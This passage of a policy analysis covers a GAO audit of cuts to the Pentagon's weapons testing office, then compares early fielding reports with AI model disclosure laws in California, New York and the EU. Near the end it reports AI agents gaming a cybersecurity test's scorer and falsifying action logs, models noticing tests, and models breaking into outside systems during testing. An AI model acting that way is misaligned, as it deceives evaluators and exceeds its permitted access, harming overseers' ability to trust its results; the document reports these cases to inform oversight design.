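In a report on the fiscal 2026 defense authorization bill, senators asked for an audit of the reorganization. GAO conducted the audit from January to June and published it on June 30 as *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It compared staffing data from before and after the order and interviewed officials from the testing office, the Deputy Secretary's office and the Pentagon agency that helped carry out the layoffs. It also reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center whose staff did much of the testing office's technical work under contract.

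The figures on posts and programs come from the office's own data, and GAO judged the staffing data reliable enough to use. The evidence about the cuts' effects is weaker because much of it comes from action officers, who each follow particular weapons programs. They know the workload best, but they also have an interest in a larger office. GAO reported their view that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Military Times (2026) pointed out that this is a risk, not a confirmed case. An audit finished a year after the cuts was very unlikely to find a confirmed case, because an undocumented fault is usually discovered only when the weapon fails in use.

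GAO gave Congress a list of matters to consider, including whether the office has enough say over its own staffing, but made no formal recommendations.

### Posts lost and partly restored

The appendix to the audit shows how many civilian posts each part of the office had.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
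| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office had regained 15 posts by January 2026, which brought it to 36 percent of the original 126. Military Times dates that recovery to September 2025. The May column adds up to only 89, probably because the table leaves out posts in units that no longer exist. The reorganization closed two directorates, one of which covered networks, space and missile defense.

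These are authorized posts, and only 106 of the 126 were filled when the order came, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Measured against those 106 people, the January figure is 42 percent. At the time of the order, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) reported a fall from about 94 staff to 46, but the 46 includes 15 members of the armed forces, whom GAO's table leaves out.

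The recovery has been uneven. The cyber program has nearly all its posts back, while the land warfare area has 5 of its former 19. The naval area has about half its former posts, although the Navy owned most of the systems in recent early fielding reports.

The office also no longer has senior executives as deputy directors. They had roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the services. Action officers now do those jobs in addition to their own. GAO found that the former deputies' rank had contributed to how relevant the services considered the office, according to an August letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Rank matters for early fielding because the office depends on the services for most of its data. The director told GAO he was trying to make the deputy jobs senior supervisory posts.

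### Why the counts of the oversight list differ

GAO counted 265 programs on the oversight list in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Critics of the cuts usually cite a drop from 251 to 152.

| Date | Programs | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2021 | 237 | GAO |
| Fiscal 2022 | 243 | GAO |
| Fiscal 2023 | 266 | GAO |
| Fiscal 2024 | 265 | GAO |
| August 5, 2025 | 251 | A Pentagon letter to Senator Warren |
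| August 7, 2025 | 152 | Critics' count of the newly posted list |
| Fiscal 2025 | 173 | GAO |

The Pentagon told Warren in a letter that the list had 251 programs. Two days later, the testing office posted a much shorter list dated July 31, before the Pentagon's letter. An October letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) gives the number of programs removed as 94 in one place and 99 in another. Subtracting 99 from 251 leaves 152, the critics' figure for the programs still on the list.

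The testing office has said that the list had 173 systems in September 2025. The office may have added about 20 programs in the weeks after August 7, or the public list may have left out some that GAO counted, such as classified programs. The second explanation seems more likely because the office labeled the public file an extract. The cut is similar either way, 35 percent by GAO's count and 39 percent by the critics'.

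Staff shortages do not explain every removal. Military Times reports that some programs were removed because they had finished testing, been canceled or merged, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. Some of this happens every year. But the list had stayed between 237 and 266 programs for four years, so the loss of 92 in the year of the reorganization is unlikely to be a coincidence.

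The removals included operational testing of the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which is meant to replace part of the Black Hawk helicopter fleet. Warren's office objected that the Army was trying to speed up the aircraft program before testing was complete. The testing office also dropped several missile-warning satellite programs. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* found that several prominent programs remained on the list for live-fire review only, as did the Army's new rifle.

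If the Army put the new aircraft into use early, the director would still have to send Congress a report, as long as the program met the general definition of a major program. But nobody in the office would have been following its operational tests.

### The middle-tier programs

Programs in the middle tier of acquisition are among the most likely to reach troops before full testing, because the Pentagon designed that route for speed. In fiscal 2024, Congress gave the testing office $10.6 million to oversee more of these programs. In February 2026, the office's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 of them, about 14 percent, according to GAO figures in the letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

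Some of the other 95 or so programs may not have needed review because they are small prototypes that no unit will ever take to war. But action officers told GAO that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire testing requirements. The office's charter does not mention the middle tier, and one of GAO's questions for Congress is whether to explicitly require oversight of these programs.

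### How the same law can produce fewer reports

In this invented example, the Army is developing a small drone through the middle tier and decides to send 20 to Europe in March.

The drone is too cheap to meet the general definition of a major program, so the director must designate it as one. An understaffed office has a reason not to designate it, because each new program needs an action officer. If the director leaves the drone off the list, the Army can deploy it without triggering any report.

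Even if the drone is on the list, its action officer still has to find out about the deployment, because the law does not require the Army to tell the office. An officer with three programs might hear of it at a planning meeting in February, while one with eight might skip that meeting and not find out until May.

The officer then needs the test data. The Institute for Defense Analyses manages the office's central data store, and GAO found that action officers lost access for about two months when Hegseth's order stopped the institute's contract. In the example, the officer might have to ask the Army for each file separately. The office also lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder to work on classified programs.

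The office also needs staff who understand the data, and GAO found gaps in expertise, particularly in electronic warfare. An officer who has spent a career on ships may not notice that testers jammed a drone with equipment that a modern enemy no longer uses. The report would still reach Congress and be counted, but it would omit the drone's main weakness.

The law sets no fixed deadline. An overloaded office could send the report in December, nine months after the deployment, and say that this was as soon as practicable.

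Small losses at several steps compound. Suppose there are ten early deployments a year, and the office has 90 percent of the systems on its list, notices 90 percent of those deployments and finishes 90 percent of the reports within the year. It then writes 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 7.3 reports. If the three shares fall to 70, 80 and 80 percent, it writes about 4.5, a drop of almost two-fifths, even though no single share has fallen by as much as a quarter.

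The shorter list has not made up for the loss of staff. Before the order, the office had 265 programs and 126 posts, or 2.1 programs per post. Afterward it had 173 programs and 45 posts, or 3.8 per post. Some of those posts are administrative, so action officers carry more than the average. The office also lost most of its contract staff, whom Air & Space Forces Magazine put at 100 to 200 people, so the real increase in workload is probably larger.

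Faster fielding, by contrast, pushes the number of reports up. If the Pentagon fields more weapons before testing ends, the office may write more reports than it used to while covering a smaller share of early deployments.

### Why the fiscal 2025 count proves little

The office issued seven early fielding reports in fiscal 2025, as many as in any year with a known count. This doesn't show that the cuts were harmless, because Hegseth ordered them almost eight months into the fiscal year, after the office had issued its reports on the Next Generation Jammer and the Navy's jet software. The third Triton report is dated May, the month of the order. The report on the Army's rifle followed in June, but soldiers had carried out the assessment the previous October, when the office still had its full staff.

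Only about four months of the fiscal year remained after the order. At seven reports a year, the office would issue an average of between two and three in that time, and by chance alone it would issue none about 9 percent of the time. Even if it had issued no reports that summer, that would have been weak evidence that the order did harm.

Fiscal 2026 is the first full year after the cuts, and the annual report on it is due by January 31, 2027. That year's count will also be weak evidence of whether the cuts reduced the number of reports. If the normal rate is seven reports a year, the office would issue four or fewer in about one year in six with no change in staff. If the cuts had lowered the true rate to 4.5, distinguishing the fall from chance would take roughly three years of counts. By then the office might have changed its staffing or its method of listing reports again.

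The dates of individual reports could show a problem sooner. If the gap between fielding and reporting grew from four months to a year for most systems, that would be hard to explain by chance. Outsiders could measure the gap only if the services disclosed when they put each system into use.

### The Pentagon's case for a smaller office

Hegseth based his order on what he called a comprehensive internal review. According to the order, the review found redundant and nonessential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. In a press release quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon said the change "returns DOT&E to its statutory intent as an oversight body" and places greater trust in the services.

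The charge of duplication has some merit. Each service's own operational testers run the tests and write evaluations, and the office's staff then review much of the same material. Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force and earlier the Pentagon's acquisition chief, called the office valuable but burdensome. He told the magazine that its scope had grown over the years and that "scaling it back might make some sense". Greg Zacharias, once the office's chief scientist, strongly opposed the cuts but acknowledged that it performed many "unstated functions", such as promoting new testing technology.

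Other former officials defended the office's second review. William LaPlante, the acquisition chief in the Biden administration, doubted that the Air Force's test center alone has the influence to get a fault fixed. He argued that the people who built a weapon may not tell their superiors that the testing was poor, whereas Congress and the press pay attention when the office says so. Senators made much the same argument when Congress created the office in 1983. This argument supports keeping an independent reviewer but doesn't establish how many people the reviewer needs.

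The savings are plausible in accounting terms. The office had spent about $389 million in fiscal 2025 by the time of the order, much of it on contracts, and Hegseth gave it seven days to end its contractor support. But the net saving depends on whether the services now pay for the same analysis themselves, and on the cost of repairing faults the office would have caught. The Navy spent more than two years' worth of the expected savings on carrier torpedo defenses that it later removed. That example gives the critics only limited support, because the office's critical reports did not stop the Navy from spending the money.

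The review has not persuaded Congress. In 2025 and again in August 2026, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked for the studies behind it and the origin of the $300 million estimate. Bertuca (2025) reported in *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers* that the Republican-led appropriations committee had also asked Hegseth to explain the cuts. In January 2026, House and Senate negotiators proposed $336 million for Pentagon testing activities, including the office. According to Capaccio in *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth*, this was about $18 million more than the White House had requested. The negotiators also wanted a report on the effects of the cuts within 60 days of the law's enactment, but the committees still did not have it in May. In June, the office was analyzing its own workforce and workload.

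The argument for speed is the most serious of the three. In a November 2025 speech about a wider overhaul of weapons buying, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon would accept a greater chance of buying something flawed so that troops are less likely to fight without something they need. The mine-resistant trucks of the Iraq war show that this can be the right choice.

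But the argument applies poorly to early fielding reports. A service can field a weapon without waiting for one, so cutting the staff who write them does not get weapons to the troops any sooner. The office can delay a program by refusing to approve a test plan or by being late with the report required before full-rate production, but the Navy fielded the jammer and the Triton despite its refusals. If speed is the aim, the Pentagon could have shortened those approvals and kept the staff who warn commanders about the weapons they are getting.

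Some critics suspect another motive. Warren's office cited press reports that Hegseth was retaliating against the testing office for putting Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield, on its oversight list. Zacharias also thought the Pentagon wanted to field such projects quickly: "No testers, no failures." Neither has produced documents showing such a motive.

### The removal of the public annual reports

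On July 30, 2026, the testing office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Earlier that month, its publications page had also linked to a May oversight list that anyone could open. The page now links only to a list that requires a Common Access Card, the identity card the Pentagon issues to its personnel and some contractors.

The Pentagon gave security as its reason, and an official said the office had moved the reports to a secure network. In a statement in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" from the reports into detailed profiles of US weaknesses. The concern is reasonable in principle. One annual entry may show only that a radar often breaks down, but 25 years of entries, combined with budget documents and ship schedules,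 could help an enemy guess when a particular ship is vulnerable.

Removing the old reports does little for security, however. They had been public for years, and any serious adversary could have copied them. POGO found that the files were still on the Pentagon's website on August 17, where anyone with the exact address could open them. POGO has since posted its own collection. The security argument is stronger for future reports, because nobody has copied them yet.

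Critics argue that the removal is illegal under two sections of Title 10. Section 139, the office's charter, requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report that "does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". Section 122a requires the Pentagon to post on a public website the reports it must by law send to Congress. POGO concludes that the removal appears to violate federal law and that it is unclear how a wish for better security could override these requirements.

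Section 139 is the weaker support for that view, because it governs what Congress receives and does not mention a website. The director could comply by sending the unclassified version to the committees. But the section undercuts the Pentagon's reasoning, because readers should not need an access card to see a text that by law needs no dissemination controls.

Section 122a requires the Pentagon to post reports online, with exceptions, including one for information that the Secretary decides to withhold for national security reasons. The Pentagon could rely on that exception, although it would be applying it to reports it had published as safe to release. The fiscal 2026 defense spending law contains a similar requirement, also with exceptions, according to the explanatory statement published by the Senate Appropriations Committee.

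Section 122a covers annual reports, and it appears to cover unclassified early fielding reports too, such as the second Triton report, because the law also requires the director to send those to Congress. It does not cover the many early fielding reports that are classified.

Warren and Norcross wrote to Hegseth on August 12, asking the Pentagon to restore the reports and answer 26 questions by August 26. Congress could also respond through the annual defense authorization bill. The House passed its version on July 22, a week before the links disappeared. That version includes a section on the office's deputy directors, according to Bill Sponsor. The Senate failed to bring its own version to the floor, and in mid-September the two chambers were about to begin negotiating a final text, POGO (2026) reported.

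The official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not say whether future annual reports would be available only on the secure network. If they are, the public will lose its main source of information on how many early fielding reports the office writes and which systems they cover.

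## What AI developers must disclose when they release a model

California and the European Union require developers to report on the risks of their most capable AI models, and New York will do the same from January 1, 2027. The report is usually due by the day of release, so it comes earlier than many early fielding reports. But the company that built the model writes the report, whereas an office independent of the weapons programs writes the Pentagon's.

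The laws cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Developers often describe these models' abilities, safety tests and known risks in a document called a system card. A system card can satisfy the California and New York rules if it contains the required information.

### Three laws, a code and an accord

*California SB 53* (2025), in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its requirements are greatest for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the law's approach as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency.

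New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act copies most of California's reporting rules. Companies do not have to comply with it until the new year.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended the act, mainly by postponing rules for high-risk AI systems and reducing paperwork for smaller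 firms.

A code of practice describes in detail the duties that the act states only briefly. Companies can sign the code or show in some other way that they comply with the act. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. President Trump signed the accord on September 29, 2026, with leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI.

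| Duty | What triggers it | Who writes the report | What it must contain | Who receives it | When it is due | Must use or release wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fielding report | A decision to use or fund a major weapon before the full-rate decision | The testing office | Opinions on the adequacy of testing, effectiveness and suitability | The Secretary of Defense and congressional committees; it need not be public | As soon as practicable after the decision | No |
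| California's SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The developer | Basic facts and, from large developers, summaries of risk assessments and their results | The public | Before or at release | Only until the developer publishes the report |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Same as California | The developer | Same as California | The public | Before or at release | Same as California, and a large developer must also have filed a statement about its ownership |
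| EU AI Act, without the code | Putting a general-purpose model on the market | The developer | Technical documentation, including test results for models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office, on request; it need not be public | When the AI Office asks | Not for a report |
| EU code of practice | Putting a model with systemic risk on the market | The developer | Reasons for accepting the risks, test results, safeguards and outside evaluations | The AI Office; the public gets a summary in some cases | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Until the company judges the risks acceptable |
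| White House accord | None tied to a release | The company's internal team and an outside auditor | Whether safety controls work | A committee of the company's board; it need not be public | No date for a finished audit | No |

### Release, updates and internal use

In California and New York, a company must provide a report when it deploys a model. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines deployment as making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access for outside testers does not count if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If a company gave an unreleased model to forty banks so that they could look for security flaws in their own software, that would probably count as deployment, even if the company called it a preview.

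Outsiders can usually see that a company has released a model, so they can notice if the report is missing. They often can't do this with weapons. The EU also requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold, or of the company learning that it will, so the regulator doesn't have to notice on its own.

Updates are harder to handle, as they are for weapons software. California requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer decides which changes are substantial and must explain how in a published safety framework. A company that counts few changes as substantial could release several updates under one report. Under the EU code, changes that may require an updated report include further training, access to new tools and more computing power when the model runs. The code also requires companies to update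 the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when they plan to release a better model within a month. The early fielding law sets no schedule for updating reports.

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. In New York, the state must agree to any other schedule, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. These summaries are the part of the AI laws most like a classified early fielding report, because the model is already in use and only officials can read about the danger.

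### What the company has to reveal

Every frontier developer in California must publish seven basic items about a new model, such as its release date, the languages it supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. None of these items concerns how dangerous the model is. Only large developers, those above a revenue threshold, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took to follow their safety frameworks. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that it might then need to pass another law.

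These laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly. In the New York text, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so a developer need not assess what might go wrong if the Pentagon uses its model lawfully.

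California does not prescribe any tests or require an opinion on whether a company's tests were adequate. Suppose a company's framework calls for two tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and its staff run both with simple questions that no determined attacker would rely on. The company can accurately report that it ran its tests and found little risk. Under the rules for weapons, the testing office would have to give an opinion on whether those tests were adequate.

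The EU code requires enough detail for a regulator to form that opinion. The full report, called a Model Report, must include all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and explain how the company ran and scored each test. It must compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. The company must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. If the samples showed that testers had used only simple questions, the Office could discount a reassuring score.

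The public sees much less of this. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025), a company publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. Outsiders have similarly limited access to the classified report on the Ford carrier.

In California, a company may redact its published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

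### The EU's allowance for late reports

The closest parallel to the early fielding duty is a provision of the EU code. A company must normally give the AI Office its full report by the time it puts a model on the market. It may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay and the Office believes the company is acting in good faith. The extension is meant to make it easier to put the model on the market.

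Suppose a company releases a model on March 1, 2027, and sends the interim report that day. The full report is due by March 22. In the interim report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what could undermine that reasoning and how it decided to release the model. It must also describe any important ways the model changes the wider risks from AI. But it can leave out the detailed test results, the samples, the description of safeguards and the outside evaluators' reports, so the AI Office may wait up to three weeks for most of the evidence behind the company's conclusion.

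Congress learns from an early fielding report what the testing office thinks of the evidence, but the service does not have to explain why it fielded the weapon. The AI Office, by contrast, would first learn the company's reasons for releasing a model and might discover three weeks later that a test was missing.

The Pentagon's report comes early because testing is unfinished, whereas the code requires a company to judge the risks acceptable before release. The code also commits the company to creating the Model Report before release, so read strictly, it allows only the delivery to be late. But an interim report would have little purpose if the full one were always complete by then, so allowing one makes more sense if companies may still be writing up their results. The danger is that some of the tests may be unfinished too, and the AI Office might not realize this until the full report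 arrives.

A deadline of fifteen business days is still much stricter than "as soon as practicable", under which the report on the Army's rifle came fifteen months after fielding. California's law also narrows the gap. If the company in the example also releases the model in California on March 1, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and results by that day, and the AI Office can read them.

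### Rules that can delay a release

None of the three laws makes a developer wait for the government to decide whether a model is safe. California does make publishing the report a condition of release, but a company can meet it by posting the report when it releases the model.

A company's own safety framework can set a stronger condition on release. Large developers in California must comply with the frameworks they publish, so if a framework forbids releasing a type of model without a particular safeguard, doing so breaks the law. But the company writes the framework and can change it, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. It could in principle drop the safeguard on the day of a release and explain the decision a month later.

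Under the EU code, a company may proceed only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests and failures of its safeguards. It must usually define measurable levels of risk in advance, including at least one that the model has not reached. If the risks are too high, the company must take steps such as restricting, withholding or recalling the model. It must also add safeguards and assess the risks again. The company itself decides whether it has met this condition for release. The Commission's main check is its enforcement powers, which include requests for information, access to models and recalls.

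From January, New York's act takes the unusual step of barring large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts, but doesn't cover the safety of its models. Companies that fail to file face a penalty of $1,000 a day. New York will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed, so outsiders can see which companies the state expects to report.

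### Outside evaluators and auditors

The company's own account is easier to trust if someone else has tested the model. The EU code requires companies to include available reports from outside evaluators who took part in the tests, or to justify having none. The evaluators control the publication of their findings, subject to any duty of confidentiality.

The code also provides for independent testing after release. A company must normally give a sufficient number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Their findings could come closer to an independent assessment than the company's own report does. But the company sets the criteria for choosing the evaluators,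 and no one has to produce a verdict by a set date.

The US government may get to examine some models before release under a voluntary arrangement. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to a June order, advises companies to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. On September 9, ARI (2026), an AI policy group, and its allies wrote to Trump to object to the confidential process and ask him to release the framework for these reviews, which the administration had still not published. An outside review before release could reveal faults earlier than an early fielding report would, but the public could not judge the review without knowing its rules.

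The White House accord calls for internal controls on frontier models, a company team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee that receives the reports, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding.

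The accord originally had no dates. In early December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that they are to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. A company can therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract with one who has not yet examined anything. There is no deadline for finishing the audit, and the company could release several models before it is done.

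The auditor is also less independent than the testing office, because the company hires the auditor and the findings go to the company's board. An auditor may still find serious faults, and a board may be able to act on them faster than Congress could. But if the board does nothing, outsiders may never learn of the warning.

Leading developers also made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, and their public records of keeping them varied widely. The new accord will probably be easier to assess, because outsiders can at least check whether each company has named an auditor and announced its plan by the agreed dates.

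### Late reports and alleged breaches

Before these laws applied, companies sometimes released models without a safety document. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

California's SB 53 would now forbid a developer from waiting three weeks after release to publish a report on any model above the law's computing threshold. The rule would apply even to a release labeled experimental if third parties could use the model. OpenAI's reason for omitting a model card, that the model was not at the frontier, could still be valid in some cases, because a model below the threshold needs no report. But the threshold is based on the computing power used in training, so a company can't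 avoid the duty merely by saying that a model is not at the frontier.

Company documents had already covered some of what regulators wanted. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft of the EU code with leading AI companies' public documents, collecting relevant passages for each safety measure in the draft. These passages can show that a measure has a precedent in the industry, but they are weaker evidence of what companies do, because a company can describe a test in its framework and then skip it for a particular model.

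In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behavior such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group said that the model had reached the high-risk level but that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

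OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the wording in the model's safety report by describing narrower conditions for requiring the safeguards. OpenAI published that report on time, with the model, so the dispute was about whether it had followed its own rules. If the Midas Project was right, publishing on time did not prevent a breach, but it gave outsiders the information they needed to challenge the release. OpenAI's reply also shows why a company's wording matters, because a framework with vague conditions is harder to violate and harder for a state to enforce.

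Several serious failures have happened during testing, before any release report was due. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems from test environments, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. New York's definition of a critical safety incident might not cover such a break-in. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a catastrophic harm must meet the high thresholds described above. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count without causing injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The broader EU code requires a company to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and this duty covers the model's whole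 life, including development.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 before it passed, but in August 2026 the company argued that the law should go further. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face the month before. An expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* puts the maximum penalty in California at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. New York's maximum is the same for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, the state penalties are small compared with what a few weeks' delay might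 cost, so bad publicity may be the stronger reason to publish on time.

The state laws could also be vulnerable in court. xAI has sued over a different California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The company argues that the law violates its right to free speech, destroys the value of its trade secrets and is too vague. If the court struck the law down under the strictest free speech standard, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act less. The early fielding duty does not raise the same free speech problem, because Congress requires a government office, not a private company, to report.

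## Whether an early fielding report would suit frontier AI

An early fielding duty for AI would apply when a developer puts a frontier model into use before a defined set of evaluations is finished. An independent public body would then have to tell the legislature what testers had examined, what they had found and what was still unknown. The body could not block or delay the release.

An early fielding report for frontier AI would require an agreed set of evaluations, a body with access to the model, and a trigger that takes effect when the danger arises. The report would also have to arrive while people could still act on it, without helping attackers or revealing trade secrets. Weapons meet most of these conditions more easily than AI models do.

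### Similar proposals

Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this duty for AI. The closest plan would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests AI models, to evaluate a model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes such a rule for binding developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to finish in time.

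A model released because the deadline had passed would be in much the same position as a missile deployed before its operational test. If CAISI then had to tell Congress which evaluations were unfinished, the plan would closely resemble an early fielding report.

Other proposals differ in who writes the report or what has to wait for it. The FRONTIER Act reached the House on July 23, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation* (2026). The commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the act's main parts as transparency reports, independent audits, incident reporting and an emergency authority. Developers would have to write the transparency reports themselves, as they do under existing state laws.

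Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them. According to Congress Docket's summary, one of the bill's stated purposes is to give Congress empirical data for overseeing AI. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* also argues for requiring a review before release, comparing AI with cars, medicine and nuclear energy. Under its plan, no model that failed the review would be released to the public.

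Supporters of a gate can fairly object that a report alone is too weak, because a company could release a dangerous model and the legislature would learn of the danger when millions of people were already using it. But a gate needs a pass mark, and the government must trust that mark enough to keep a valuable product off the market. A body that only reports doesn't have to set a mark, so it can work with poor evidence as long as it says the evidence is poor.

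The weapons law pairs its reporting duty with a gate at full-rate production, which gives programs a reason to finish testing. AI has no obvious equivalent. A developer can release a model to its whole market on the first day, and after that a reporting duty gives it little reason to complete the remaining evaluations. A staged release might add a gate to the proposal, though a narrower one than Third Way wants. The developer could offer a preview to a limited group under an early report, then open the model to everyone once it had finished the evaluations.

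### Deciding what counts as early

Early fielding has a definite meaning for weapons because each has an initial operational test, with a plan that the testing office has approved. A general-purpose model has no single mission to test, since a student may use it to revise an essay while a bank uses it to look for flaws in its software.

Vague terms could stall the duty for years. The Institute for Security and Technology complains that "severe risk" triggers several provisions of the framework it reviewed but is never defined there. The institute also points to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, the definition of which incidents companies must report was still not settled.

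One answer is for the body to define the tests by publishing a list each year of, say, six evaluations covering dangers that current laws name, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model would count as early if any of the six was unfinished on the day of release. Experts would not have to agree on a passing score, so the lack of agreed standards is a weaker argument against a report than against requiring models to pass before release. The list would miss some dangers, as the Next Generation Jammer's operational test did.

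It is harder to know whether the tests measure what they seem to. Unlike a rifle, some AI models notice when they are being tested and may behave differently. They can also try to cheat. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on large numbers of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had used the published paper about the test to work out how the automated scorer might judge them. Some then looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale.

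The proposal can still work despite this problem, because the testing office already judges the test separately from the weapon. If a model scores well after identifying a situation as a possible test, the report can describe the score as limited evidence, like a missile's hits on an undefended barge. A bad score is more informative. If a model gives dangerous help even after identifying a possible test, there is little reason to expect better behavior in ordinary use.

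### Who could write the report

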